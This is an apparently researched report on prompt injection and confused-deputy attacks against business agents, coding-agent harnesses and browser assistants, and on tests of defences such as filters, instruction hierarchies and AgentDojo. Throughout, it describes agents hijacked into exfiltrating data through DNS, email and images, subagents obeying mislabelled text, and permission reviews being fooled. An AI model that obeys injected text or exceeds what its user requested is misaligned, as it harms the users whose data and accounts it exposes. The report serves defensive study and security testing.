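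Trusted URLs was supposed to remove unapproved addresses from the agent's output. Zenity got data past it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to find a website's server. A DNS lookup happens before any page loads and can carry information to whoever controls the domain. Nobody had to click anything, and the attacker never logged in to the victim's Salesforce account.

Zenity reported SalesBleed in June, and Salesforce finished fixing the removal of addresses on 18 August. Zenity pointed out that an attacker could have used the injected text to request anything the agent's record-query tool could reach, which in a typical CRM includes accounts and contacts. A narrower query tool would have reduced the data lost through all three exits. An agent that summarises one new lead, for example, has no obvious need to search the others, although a salesperson may want it to compare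 them.

### Copilot Studio and an unusual CVE

Companies use Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build their own agents and connect them to their data, including data held outside Microsoft's products. In July 2025 Zenity demonstrated an attack on a replica it had built of a customer-service agent. The consulting firm McKinsey had made the original with Copilot Studio, and it served as a "flagship example" of the product. An email from the attacker led the replica to reply with customer data from Salesforce. The attack combined the agent's access to a mailbox, its connection to Salesforce and its ability to answer email.

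Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) called the report sobering but warned that security researchers often exaggerate. Because Zenity attacked a replica, its test provides little evidence about the safeguards on McKinsey's real agent. But it shows that a company could follow a prominent example and end up with an agent that gives customer records to a stranger.

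Microsoft rated the flaw critical and issued a fix within two months. In *AgentFlayer*, Zenity Labs' researchers judge from their own tests that the fix was mainly a filter for injected instructions. Their original emails stopped working, but they did not think the fix made Copilot Studio agents safe.

Capsule reported another leak from Copilot Studio on 24 November 2025, which it called ShareLeak. This time the attacker's text came through a SharePoint form. The agent took the text as instructions and used its connected actions to email customer data to the attacker. According to Capsule, the agent sent the data even when Microsoft's safety mechanism had flagged the activity as suspicious.

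Microsoft repaired the flaw on 15 January 2026 and published the identifier CVE-2026-21520 a week later, with a severity of 7.5. Claw Times reported in April that the patch had not fully prevented data from leaving. It seems to have misread Capsule's finding about the ignored warning, which apparently describes the product before the repair. In the SC Media commentary *After the identity fix*, the engineer Nik Kale criticizes Microsoft more narrowly, for closing one path for the data without fixing the underlying problem.

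Capsule considered it "highly unusual" to assign a CVE to a prompt injection in an agent platform. EchoLeak had received one the year before, but it affected a product whose tools Microsoft had chosen. Copilot Studio's customers choose their own tools, so the supplier can argue that a leak comes from how the customer built the agent. Capsule found much the same weakness, PipeLeak, in Salesforce's platform, but Salesforce did not assign it a CVE.

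CVEs also fit hosted agents poorly. A security team normally uses a CVE to check whether it runs an affected version, then installs a newer one. MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the entry in the public CVE catalogue, lists Copilot Studio as affected but gives no version number, because Microsoft runs the software and changed it for everyone. The CVE still gives customers a public date, and a company whose agents read SharePoint forms before 15 January can search its logs for messages that should not have gone out. Salesforce's customers had no such identifier to search for with PipeLeak.

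| Finding | Made public | Entry | How data left | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity's replica agent in Copilot Studio | July 2025 | Email | Email reply | Mainly an injection filter |
| ForcedLeak in Agentforce | September 2025 | Web-to-Lead form | Image on a lapsed domain | Domain secured, Trusted URLs |
| ShareLeak in Copilot Studio | January 2026 (CVE), April 2026 (details) | SharePoint form | Email | One path closed |
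| PipeLeak in Agentforce | April 2026 | Public lead form | Email | Confirmation for email actions |
| SalesBleed in Agentforce | September 2026 | Web-to-Lead form | DNS | Removal of addresses corrected |

Better management of identities and credentials would not have prevented these leaks. Kale describes an agent that summarises a PDF containing hidden instructions, then changes a customer's email address to the attacker's and triggers a password reset. The agent has a valid identity, its credentials are narrow and expire quickly, and the record of who delegated what is complete. These controls can establish who is making a request, but not whether anyone asked for it.

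Kale suggests splitting dangerous operations into two steps, so that the agent prepares a draft and a separate tool carries it out after checking that the draft is recent. He treats human approval as optional. But a draft that an attacker makes the agent write would also be recent, and the attacker could presumably make the agent call the second tool as well. Without human approval or an independent record of what the user wanted, the second step would often let the attack through.

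### ServiceNow's agents recruit one another

The agents in these cases called tools, but a company can also let its agents call each other, so that one sorts incoming requests and passes the harder ones to a specialist. An agent without dangerous tools may then be able to use another agent's tools by calling that agent.

In 2025 AppOmni, a company that secures business software, studied the agents in ServiceNow, a platform that large organisations use for internal work such as IT support tickets. These agents could discover one another and share tasks. AppOmni put instructions into a record that a weak agent would read during a harmless job. The weak agent had no tool for carrying them out, so it passed the work to a stronger agent that did. The stronger agent could read and change records, and it normally acted with the permissions of the employee who had started the job, which could be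 far broader than those of the person who had written the instructions.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. That is partly fair, because the feature is meant to let an agent find another suitable agent and hand over part of a task. Whether a stranger's text could exploit the feature depended on the settings. ServiceNow put agents into the same team by default, and made each agent discoverable to its team once it was published. The underlying model also had to support discovery, and ServiceNow's standard model options did.

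Suppose that a team has $n$ agents, that $T_j$ is the set of actions agent $j$ has tools for, and that $U$ is the set of actions the employee may take. An administrator who looks only at the weak agent, number 1, would expect it to be able to do

$$T_1 \cap U$$

With discovery switched on, text that steers the weak agent may be able to cause anything in

$$(T_1 \cup T_2 \cup \dots \cup T_n) \cap U$$

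Adding a powerful agent to the team increases what every other agent on it can cause to happen. The person who adds it may be an administrator in a different department who doesn't know about the agent that reads the tickets.

AppOmni advised companies to put agents with different duties into separate teams, which limits the other agents each one can call on. It also recommended supervised execution for powerful agents, so that a person has to approve their actions. Separate teams are more dependable because software enforces the boundary, but they prevent some of the cooperation that companies wanted. Supervision allows that cooperation but requires people to approve more actions.

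A supplier can reasonably call an attack a configuration issue if it works only with certain settings, but the supplier chose the defaults, and many customers never change them. Microsoft issued a CVE for its confused-deputy flaw, while ServiceNow clarified its documentation in response to the same kind of flaw.

### How a read-only limit gets lost

Separating the teams would not settle what happens to the limits on a task when one agent properly hands it to another. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, review 89 sources on how agents receive and pass on permission. They arrange the parties in five layers: the user, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent, any subagents it starts, and the tools. In a well-formed system, authority can only stay the same or shrink as it passes along. If $S$ stands for the actions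 each party may take for one task, then

$$S_{user} \supseteq S_{main} \supseteq S_{sub}$$

Suppose a clerk asks an agent to compare a supplier's invoices with the company's orders and to change nothing. The agent passes the work to an invoice subagent. The company had already set up that subagent for several departments and given it a credential that can also approve payments.

| Stage | Where the read-only limit is | What the credential allows |
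|---|---|---|
| Clerk instructs the main agent | In the clerk's sentence | Reading invoices |
| Main agent instructs the subagent | In the new message, if the main agent repeats it | Reading invoices and approving payments |
| Subagent calls the payment system | Nowhere in the request | Reading invoices and approving payments |

The limit disappears between the agents because the clerk expressed it in words, while the payment system checks only a credential. For a requested action $a$, the payment system asks whether $a \in S_{credential}$. It should ask whether

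$$a \in S_{task} \cap S_{credential}$$

where $S_{task}$ is what the clerk delegated. Approving a payment passes the first test and fails the second. A hostile sentence in an invoice could exploit the difference, but the failure does not need an attacker. The subagent might approve a correct invoice simply because that is usually the next step, as ChatGPT had once opened a GitHub issue that its user never asked for.

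Surapani and colleagues propose checking every tool call against two records. The first shows who delegated authority to whom, and would catch the payment in this example. The second shows where the content behind the call came from. A company needs the second record when the clerk does want to pay the invoice, but text in the invoice has replaced the supplier's account number with the attacker's. That payment is within the delegated authority, and only the source of the account number is wrong.

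They argue that each important action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and remain open to challenge afterwards. In their judgement, few documented deployments reliably do all of this from end to end. This is a reading of the literature and not a measured rate, because the review ran no tests. They consider the main unsolved gaps to be enforcing permissions while an agent is running and limiting the combined effect of actions that are each permitted separately.

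### When outside text becomes the user's request

A handover can also change how much weight a model gives a piece of text. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in the harnesses of six coding agents in *When Context Gets Root*. A harness is the software that assembles a model's context and runs its tool calls. Each time it calls the model, it labels the parts of the context as system instructions, user messages or tool results. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which gives these labels different weight, so that a command in a user message counts for more than the same command in a file.

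He and colleagues reduce the labels to three levels:

$$\text{tool} < \text{user} < \text{system-effective}$$

"System-effective" covers any text that can constrain an ordinary user request, such as a developer's instructions. For a piece of content $c$, they write $P(c)$ for the level at which it first entered the agent, and $P_{har}^{(\tau)}(c)$ for the level that the harness gives it at step $\tau$. What they call instruction privilege escalation occurs when an attacker gets the harness to raise the level of hostile content, so that

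$$P_{har}^{(\tau)}(c) > P(c)$$

A main agent reads a file, which enters its context as a tool result. It then delegates a task based on that file to a subagent. The harness starts a fresh context for the subagent and presents the task as a user message, although no user wrote it. In the notation of Siu and colleagues, text that entered the main agent through the record $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$ has become the subagent's request $p$. Even if Microsoft had marked every retrieved email as untrusted, the mark would have been lost at this point unless the harness copied it into the subagent's context.

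In ordinary prompt injection, the injected text is at the tool level, and the attack works only if the model obeys it anyway. Here the text reaches the subagent falsely labelled as a user message, so the subagent can obey it just by following its training. Training a model to respect the hierarchy more strictly would therefore not fix the flaw, and might make the subagent more likely to obey the mislabelled text.

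In one of the paper's cases, the researchers gave OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, a repository containing a server program whose code plainly showed that it would let outsiders run commands on the machine. When the model read an instruction in a file to start the server, it inspected the program and refused, but when the main agent delegated the same job to a subagent, the subagent started the server.

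Codex also has an automatic permission review, in which a model examines risky actions before they run and judges whether the user wanted them. When switched on, the review correctly rated the action as high risk, but allowed it because the record seemed to show that the user had explicitly approved it. Both defences relied on the same label, although they appeared to be separate, so one false label defeated both.

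The full experiment covered 13 attack objectives, including stealing data, altering it, disrupting service and running code remotely. When the agents could execute anything, the researchers achieved every objective on all six harnesses. They also achieved all 13 under automatic permission review, which three of the harnesses offered.

An attack that achieved its objective did not necessarily do so reliably. The paper gives two average success rates. Attacks that turned tool content into a user message succeeded 97.3 per cent of the time after the escalation had taken place. If $q$ is the chance that the main agent delegates the hostile task at all, their chance of success from the beginning is $0.973q$, which could be much lower. Attacks that put tool content into the standing instructions of a custom subagent succeeded 80.3 per cent of the time, counting from the first attempt.

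These figures seem at first to conflict with the test of Claude Code that Willison described, in which every attack failed with the automatic check turned on. Claude Code is among the products that He and colleagues list as having such a check. The two teams may have used different models, and the commissioned test may have included few attacks that went through a subagent. A defence can stop hundreds of attacks of the kinds its testers thought of and still fail against one that changes the label.

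The researchers demonstrated the flaw mainly through multi-agent work, but they also reproduced it with long-term goals and scheduled tasks. A harness may store the text of either and later bring it back as a user message, so switching off subagents would not remove the whole problem. The tests used coding agents on machines the researchers controlled, with attackers who could write to the repository. The paper did not test ServiceNow, Agentforce or Copilot Studio, and business platforms that delegate between agents may handle labels differently.

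Because the harness itself applies the false label, its developers can fix much of this in ordinary code by keeping the original level attached to the text. Choosing a label is harder when the main agent has read a hostile file and then written the subagent's task in its own words.

### The Binance theft

The leaks from business agents and the attacks on coding harnesses were all demonstrations by researchers. On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The company's investigation found that they had used one of its AI tools in the theft.

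The campaign had started in June, when an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets, which hold the keys to its cryptocurrency, downloaded a tampered developer tool. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, reports that the engineer had been trying to install a popular AI coding tool. Binance noticed the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned what the engineer worked on and who the engineer's colleagues were.

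In September the attackers approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews with a fake company, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware. Binance's protection software missed the malware, which gave the attackers access to Binance's systems and let them replace legitimate tools with malicious ones.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 20 October the attackers used the AI tool together with the second engineer's computer to gain control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transactions from Binance's wallets. Within four minutes they emptied five wallets of 233 million XRP, then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies.

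Neither account of the investigation states what authority the tool held. Binance's own summary mentions only "compromised internal AI tooling", which could describe at least three different events. It lists this alongside fake interviews, malicious downloads, the takeover of employees' devices and an advanced method of authorising transactions.

The attackers may have made requests to the tool as if they were the engineer, and the tool may have carried them out with more access than the engineer had. This would be a confused deputy as Hardy described it, with the thief in the role of the customer who named the billing file. Or the tool may have had only the engineer's own access, which the attackers had already stolen, and just made that access quicker to use. The attackers may also have altered the tool itself so that it ran their code on other people's machines. That would be a compromise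 of the company's software, and they could have done the same with a tool that contained no language model.

The jump from one engineer's computer to two other developers' systems suggests that the tool, or something connected to it, reached beyond that computer. It does not show whose permissions allowed this. The accounts also contain no mention of injected instructions like those that steered Agentforce, so there is no good reason to count the theft as a prompt injection.

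The AI tool helped the attackers at one stage, when they moved from the infected computer to the wallet developers. They had already broken in by deceiving people, and they took the money with stolen credentials and the signing service. Constantin writes in the opening sentence that they used the AI tool "to take control of the exchange's wallets", but the article's timeline doesn't support so strong a claim. Greig's timeline describes the move to the other two devices without mentioning the tool. Nobody has published evidence on whether the attackers could have made that move without it.

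Binance says it has closed the entry points, rebuilt or replaced the affected systems, tightened its controls on devices and added risk checks to its wallet service. It also expanded its use of AI to detect unusual behaviour. The published list of repairs includes no change to what the internal AI tool is allowed to do. The company has hired an outside security firm to check its findings, and that firm could establish which credentials the tool used and whether its logs recorded who was giving it instructions.

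The FBI and other US agencies blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state group, but North Korea denied involvement. Binance and other platforms froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen money. Binance said it lost valuable time because it had to work out how to revoke access and authorisations while the money was leaving.

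## Browser assistants: Perplexity Comet and Claude for Chrome

An assistant in a web browser reads pages, clicks and types much as its user would. It can use any site where the user is already logged in, while a business agent can reach only the systems someone has connected to it. Perplexity, an AI search company, built its Comet browser around such an assistant. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, now called Claude in Chrome, is a browser extension. Researchers found confused-deputy flaws in both, but only the one in Comet depended on hostile text.

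### What the same-origin policy restricts

A person may have a bank's site open in one tab and a stranger's page in another, and both pages can run scripts. Browsers keep them apart with the same-origin policy. An origin is the combination of a web address's scheme (such as https), host name and port number. If a script comes from origin $o_1$ and a page from origin $o_2$, the browser generally lets the script read the page only if

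$$o_1 = o_2$$

The stranger's script can still make the browser send a request to the bank, as in cross-site request forgery, but it can't read the reply unless the bank allows it.

The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not users, who can read a bank balance in one tab and type it into a forum in another. An assistant needs the same ability because a task such as booking a flight may involve an airline's site, a calendar and a mailbox. Carrying text from one site to another is part of its intended function, and no browser rule forbids it.

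But the assistant also reads the stranger's page. Although a script on that page can read only its own origin, an attacker no longer needs a script. If the model follows instructions in the page's text, that text can affect every site where the user is logged in. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, call the same-origin policy "effectively useless" against such an attack. The policy still separates one site's scripts from another's, so Forkast's stronger claim that these browsers dismantle it is misleading.

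### Comet's two repairs

Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing its own assistant when it examined Comet in July 2025. In their demonstration, a user opened a Reddit post and asked Comet to summarise it. Someone had hidden instructions behind a spoiler tag in a comment. Comet gave the model part of the page without distinguishing it from the user's request.

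The user had only asked for a summary, but the assistant followed the instructions in the comment. It found the user's email address in their Perplexity account, read a one-time login code in their Gmail, and posted both as a reply on Reddit. The attacker could then take over the Perplexity account. An allowlist of reputable sites would not have helped, because the assistant posted the data on the same page the user had chosen to open.

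| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave found the flaw and reported it to Perplexity |
| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledged the flaw and made a first repair |
| 28 July | Brave retested Comet, found the repair incomplete and sent more details |
| 11 August | Brave gave Perplexity a week's notice of publication |
| 13 August | Brave's final test suggested that Perplexity had now fixed the flaw |
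| 20 August | Brave published its findings |
| After publication | Brave found that Perplexity had not fully stopped this kind of attack, and reported it again |

Brave does not say what either fix changed. Its last note refers to "the kind of attack described here", so a variation may have succeeded after the original comment stopped working, as later happened with Copilot for Word.

Brave quotes no statement from Perplexity, but the company acknowledged the flaw within two days and changed the browser, which shows that it accepted the finding. OpenAI, by contrast, had at first defended its leaking images as a feature. Perplexity also paid a $7,000 reward for a different flaw in Comet, according to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026).

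Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) describes another way to attack Comet, in which a screenshot of a page carries instructions to the browser's model that a human reader can't see. Marking the page's text as untrusted would not necessarily protect against words that the model reads in an image. Brave reported the flaw on 1 October 2025 and published it on 21 October, along with a flaw in another AI browser called Fellou. Willison noted at the time that it was unclear whether either company had fixed its product.

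Zenity Labs then found that hostile content could lead Comet to steal files from the user's computer and credentials from connected services, as BeyondMachines' *AI Agent Vulnerabilities Enable Hijacking in Perplexity Comet Browser* reports. Zenity demonstrated this in March 2026, according to Notebookcheck, and in August it showed that ordinary content such as an email or calendar invitation could take over five assistants: Comet, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge. Forkast reports that some of the vendors declined to issue a patch.

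### A click that no user made

Manifold Security found a flaw in Claude for Chrome that an attacker could exploit without hostile text. A button on Anthropic's website, claude.ai, could start certain tasks in the extension. The extension did not check whether a click on the button came from a person or a script, although browsers record the difference. Any other extension that could run a script on claude.ai could therefore start those tasks by imitating the user's click.

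The imitation could start only nine tasks, which Anthropic had written into the extension. Three were practice exercises for new users, and three operated the websites of DoorDash, Salesforce, and Zillow. The other three read the user's Gmail, calendar, and latest Google document with its comments.

A rogue extension may have no access to Gmail, while Claude for Chrome has it through the user's login. The forged click makes Claude use that access for the extension. As at Tymshare, the request specifies what to do but doesn't reliably show who wants it done.

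In this attack, the model correctly carries out a prompt that Anthropic wrote and that the user appears to have requested. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the flaw was present whichever Claude model the user had selected. Manifold classified it as indirect prompt injection because the attacker causes a prompt to run. That label could mislead anyone trying to fix the flaw, because the prompt contains nothing hostile for a filter to detect or for a model trained against injection to resist.

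The flaw's severity depended on whether Claude needed the user's approval to act. By default, the extension asked first, so a forged task could not read the mailbox until the user approved it. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in this mode. In "Act without asking" mode, the same flaw let the task run with no prompt, and the rating rose to 9.6.

These scores describe what an attacker might achieve. The Hacker News examined the extension's code and confirmed the flaw, but the demonstration it describes shows a script starting a task, not an attacker obtaining someone's email. The attack also works only if the victim has installed a malicious or compromised extension.

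### The repair before the finding

Manifold's finding followed an incomplete repair of ClaudeBleed, a broader flaw that the security company LayerX had reported to Anthropic on 27 April 2026. Claude for Chrome accepted messages from any script running on claude.ai without checking whose script it was, so another extension could send Claude any instructions. In LayerX's demonstrations, Claude shared a private file from Google Drive, sent email and took source code from a private GitHub repository. LayerX described Claude as a confused deputy.

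Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew of the problem and would remove the part of the extension that received these messages. The version it released on 6 May kept that part and added requests for the user's approval. LayerX found that these requests did not help if the user had chosen "Act without asking". LayerX could also open a separate panel that behaved as if the user had chosen that mode when they had not.

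In May, Anthropic also limited outside callers to the nine fixed tasks. This was a substantial improvement, since a rogue extension could no longer write its own instructions for Claude. But Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) points out that the change did not restrict who could request those tasks.

Manifold reported the forged click on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day, then closed it because the ClaudeBleed report already covered the underlying problem and "remains open pending a complete fix". Anthropic marked the ClaudeBleed report as resolved before 9 June, but Manifold found the same code in the version released on 7 July, eight releases after the one it first tested. As of 14 July, Anthropic had neither patched the flaw nor responded publicly. Outsiders could not tell whether "resolved" meant a fix was coming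 or that Anthropic had accepted the remaining risk.

Manifold also found that a setting in the URL of Claude's side panel could turn off approvals before the user saw a warning. Anthropic closed the report as "informative", arguing that only the extension uses this setting, for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended. Manifold agreed that an outsider could not reach the setting directly, but worried that a later bug might expose it. LayerX's experience with the separate panel makes that more plausible.

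Researchers continued to find problems with how the assistants identify who is giving them commands. In September, Forever Security showed that one extension could command Claude in Chrome, Comet and the assistants in Edge and Opera Neon by taking over the web page that each assistant trusted. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) reported in November that an extension could also pose as the user through Dispatch, which sends tasks from a phone to Claude's desktop application.

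### What code can check

According to Manifold, one line of code would reject forged clicks by checking the browser's record of whether a click is genuine. This check is exact, like checking an MCP proxy's list of approved applications.

This check would not be enough by itself, because a script on claude.ai might reach the extension another way. LayerX recommended that the extension authenticate the sender of each message, and that each approval cover one specific action and work only once. These changes require more work than a single check, but they are also ordinary programming.

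Comet's developers have no equivalent record to consult. A browser can label the page's text for the model, as Chaikin and Sahib recommend, but they add that output based on both that text and the user's request must still be treated as potentially unsafe. A summary has to draw on the page, so the model must still identify which kinds of influence the user would accept.

ClaudeBleed involved both kinds of weakness. LayerX exploited the missing check on the sender, but some of its requests to share files still failed. It then changed the labels on the page so that sharing a file looked harmless, and Claude shared it. Ax Sharma of Manifold told CyberScoop that this manipulation was the most sophisticated part of the attack. Authenticating the sender would have blocked LayerX's extension, but Claude would still have to rely on what it sees on pages. A hostile website controls everything on its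 own pages, though it can't relabel Google Drive's buttons.

Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, similarly separates bugs that vendors can fix from the authority an agent carries, "which no patch touches". Borah's claim that two rounds of patches in 2026 did not reduce users' exposure goes too far. According to the advisory site BeyondMachines, any website could silently send instructions to Claude's extension before version 1.0.41, released on 15 January. Both ClaudeBleed and the forged click require the attacker to get an extension into the victim's browser first, which is considerably harder than getting someone to visit a page.

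### Limits on sites and actions

Brave recommended that browsers keep assistants separate from ordinary browsing, check each action against the user's request, and always ask before a sensitive step such as sending email. OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in ChatGPT Atlas, according to *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, an account on Sahib's website. Anthropic has published the most detailed description of its assistant's limits.

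Some of these limits apply to whole categories of website. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s new Claude extension runs in Google Chrome* reported that Anthropic blocked financial, adult and pirated-content sites by default when it began testing the extension in 2025. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Claude may now open financial sites with the user's permission, but adult sites and known piracy sites remain blocked. Anthropic acknowledges that its lists are probably incomplete.

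Even complete lists would not have stopped the attack on Comet, because it used Reddit and Gmail. A trustworthy site can also appear alongside untrustworthy text. SlashGear's *AI Browsers Face A New Kind Of Attack* describes a test in which Cato Networks hid instructions in a web address and got AI browsers to display wrong medication doses while the user was on a genuine pharmaceutical site.

Limiting the assistant to the sites a task needs could do more. In the older version of Claude's side panel, users who choose to approve actions manually first see a plan listing the websites Claude would use, and Claude needs further permission to visit any others. This restores part of the separation between sites, because a plan to summarise a Reddit post would not need to include Gmail. The newer panel, which Anthropic is introducing across its subscription plans, doesn't show a list of sites first.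 In manual mode it asks before each action instead, and users can allow all actions on a site at once.

Claude for Chrome's default mode, "Automatically approve", prompts the user for approval less often. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, a classifier compares each action with the user's request. This could catch an assistant that opens a mailbox when the user wanted a summary of a Reddit post. It would be less useful against a forged click, because the classifier would presumably treat the forged task as the user's request. OpenAI's Codex had a similar problem when its permission review relied on a false label. "Act without asking" is still available as "Skip all approvals".

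Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* also lists actions that need explicit permission in every mode, including granting authorisations and entering potentially sensitive information into a website. Reading email is not on the list. Posting a login code on Reddit should count as entering sensitive information, if the system recognises the code as sensitive.

Other actions are prohibited altogether, including making purchases, creating accounts, permanently deleting files and "completing instructions from emails or web content". Software can block a purchase at a known checkout page, but enforcing the last rule again depends on distinguishing a page's instructions from its information.

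Anthropic also advises people to use a separate browser profile that has no access to sensitive accounts. This works much like a logged-out mode, because the profile has no session for those accounts. It would protect a mailbox from both hostile text and forged clicks, as long as the user had not logged in to it from that profile. But it also prevents the assistant from doing any work that involves those accounts.

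With 1Password for Claude, the password manager fills in the login, so passwords and one-time codes never enter Claude's context and Claude cannot reveal them. This does not protect a code that arrives by email, like the one in Brave's demonstration, if the assistant can read the mailbox.

Anthropic tests its safeguards by measuring how often injected text succeeds. It reports a rate of 11.2 per cent with its first safeguards in 2025 and at most 0.3 per cent for newer models in a later test. Neither figure covers forged clicks, which contain no injected text.

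## Tests of filters and of models trained to resist injection

Anthropic's figures of 11.2 and 0.3 per cent are attack success rates, the share of attack attempts that reach their goal in a given test. Such a rate depends on the attacker as well as the defence. In October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere retested 12 published defences, most with reported rates near zero. Attacks that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

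### Filters and ranked instructions

A filter is a classifier or rule that inspects text and blocks what looks like an attack, like the one in Copilot that the ReLeak researchers got past. Many filters are small language models trained on both harmless text and known attacks. A company can put one in front of any product without changing the main model. But the filter often has to judge a passage without knowing what the user wanted, which is hard because ordinary office email is full of instructions.

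The other main defence is to train the model to follow an instruction hierarchy. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares existing models to an operating system that runs every instruction in kernel mode, where a program has full control of the machine. It proposes teaching models to defer to the more privileged instruction when two conflict. The first version had three levels of privilege, and its developers trained GPT-3.5 on artificial examples of conflicts between them, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). The 2026 paper proposes a five-level hierarchy. No earlier published method had more than three or four levels, or penalised a model more heavily in training for a more serious violation.

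Training makes a model less likely to obey the wrong source, but it does not enforce privilege levels the way an operating system does. It also relies on text being labeled with the correct source, so it did not protect the coding agents whose harnesses presented text from a file as a user's request.

### How AgentDojo scores an agent

*AgentDojo* (2024) describes a test that several developers of defences have since used. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues built it at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs, the company behind the MCP demonstrations. It simulates an office with email and a calendar, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has a list of user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, and a list of injection tasks, which are an attacker's goals, such as getting a security code sent to a stranger.

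The test pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting. For the office, Slack, travel and bank settings, the first version had

$$(40 \times 6) + (21 \times 5) + (20 \times 7) + (16 \times 9) = 629$$

pairs. By 2026 there were over 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), which adds that the attacker's text appears where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as in the body of an email.

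An agent gets three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks it completes when nobody is attacking. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task without side effects that serve the attacker. The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is achieved. The first two scores are needed because an agent that refuses to do anything has an attack success rate of zero.

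Ordinary code determines each result by checking the simulated accounts afterwards, for example to see whether money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge, because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

In 2024 the models completed fewer than 66 per cent of the user tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25 per cent of the pairs of user and attacker tasks, and adding a filter reduced that to 8 per cent. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones often failed to complete the attacker's task even after the injection had worked. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect a model's lack of ability rather than resistance to injection.

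AgentDojo came with generic attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is extremely easy to build a weak defence that stops any one specific attack, and they wanted other researchers to add attacks designed for each defence.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks, a stronger kind of test in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. In most of these attacks, software proposed an attack, observed the result and used it to improve the next attempt. Ten of the defences were meant to stop injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to misuse the model.

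The table covers seven of the injection defences, which the researchers tested on 80 AgentDojo pairs. The fixed attack is a single template supplied with the benchmark, and the adaptive attack could make up to 800 attempts on each pair. All columns except the last are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | How it works | User tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Adaptive attack on GPT-5 Mini |
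|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
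| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares the tool calls | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but it roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. PromptGuard had little effect on either the agent's usefulness or the attacks. Nasr and colleagues are unsure whether the filters would keep their small benefit if tuned to block harmless text less often. The researchers still consider filters worth having because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attackers.

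Training models to resist injection gave no better protection. MetaSecAlign, a version of the Llama 3.3 model trained this way, had a reported attack success rate of 2 per cent on AgentDojo, but the adaptive attack reached 96 per cent. StruQ, another trained defence, failed in every case the researchers tried. Data Sentinel, which gives a model a small secret task and treats failure to complete it as a sign of injection, also failed in every case, although its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. Adaptive attacks beat the two jailbreak defences 98 and 100 per cent of the time.

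Knowing how the defence worked helped the attacker but was not essential. Against MELON on Llama 3.3, the attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time with no knowledge of the defence and 95 per cent with full knowledge of it.

GPT-5 Mini resisted the attacks much better than the other models. The fixed attack never worked on it, and some defences brought the adaptive attack's success rate down to about half. Nasr and colleagues believe the adaptive attack would have broken this model too with a larger budget, but did not test this. They also left out designs such as CaMeL, which plan an agent's steps before it reads outside text, because their attack could not have succeeded in most of the chosen pairs.

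### The human contest

The researchers also ran an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. It had 40 challenges based on AgentDojo, some with a defence and some without. Contestants beat every challenge. They did not know whether they faced a defence, but they could watch the agent's tool calls and try again.

Human contestants and software both attempted 29 of the scenarios. The contestants together succeeded in all 29, and the software succeeded in 69 per cent. This comparison favours the contestants, because many people could work on each scenario while the software had a single run. Only three individuals attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the software.

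The share of individual submissions that worked varied widely. It was 43.7 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Flash with Spotlighting, but only 0.2 or 0.3 per cent against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, depending on the model's reasoning setting. Contestants still hijacked GPT-5 Mini, so the low figures alone would make it seem safer than it was.

### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates safety

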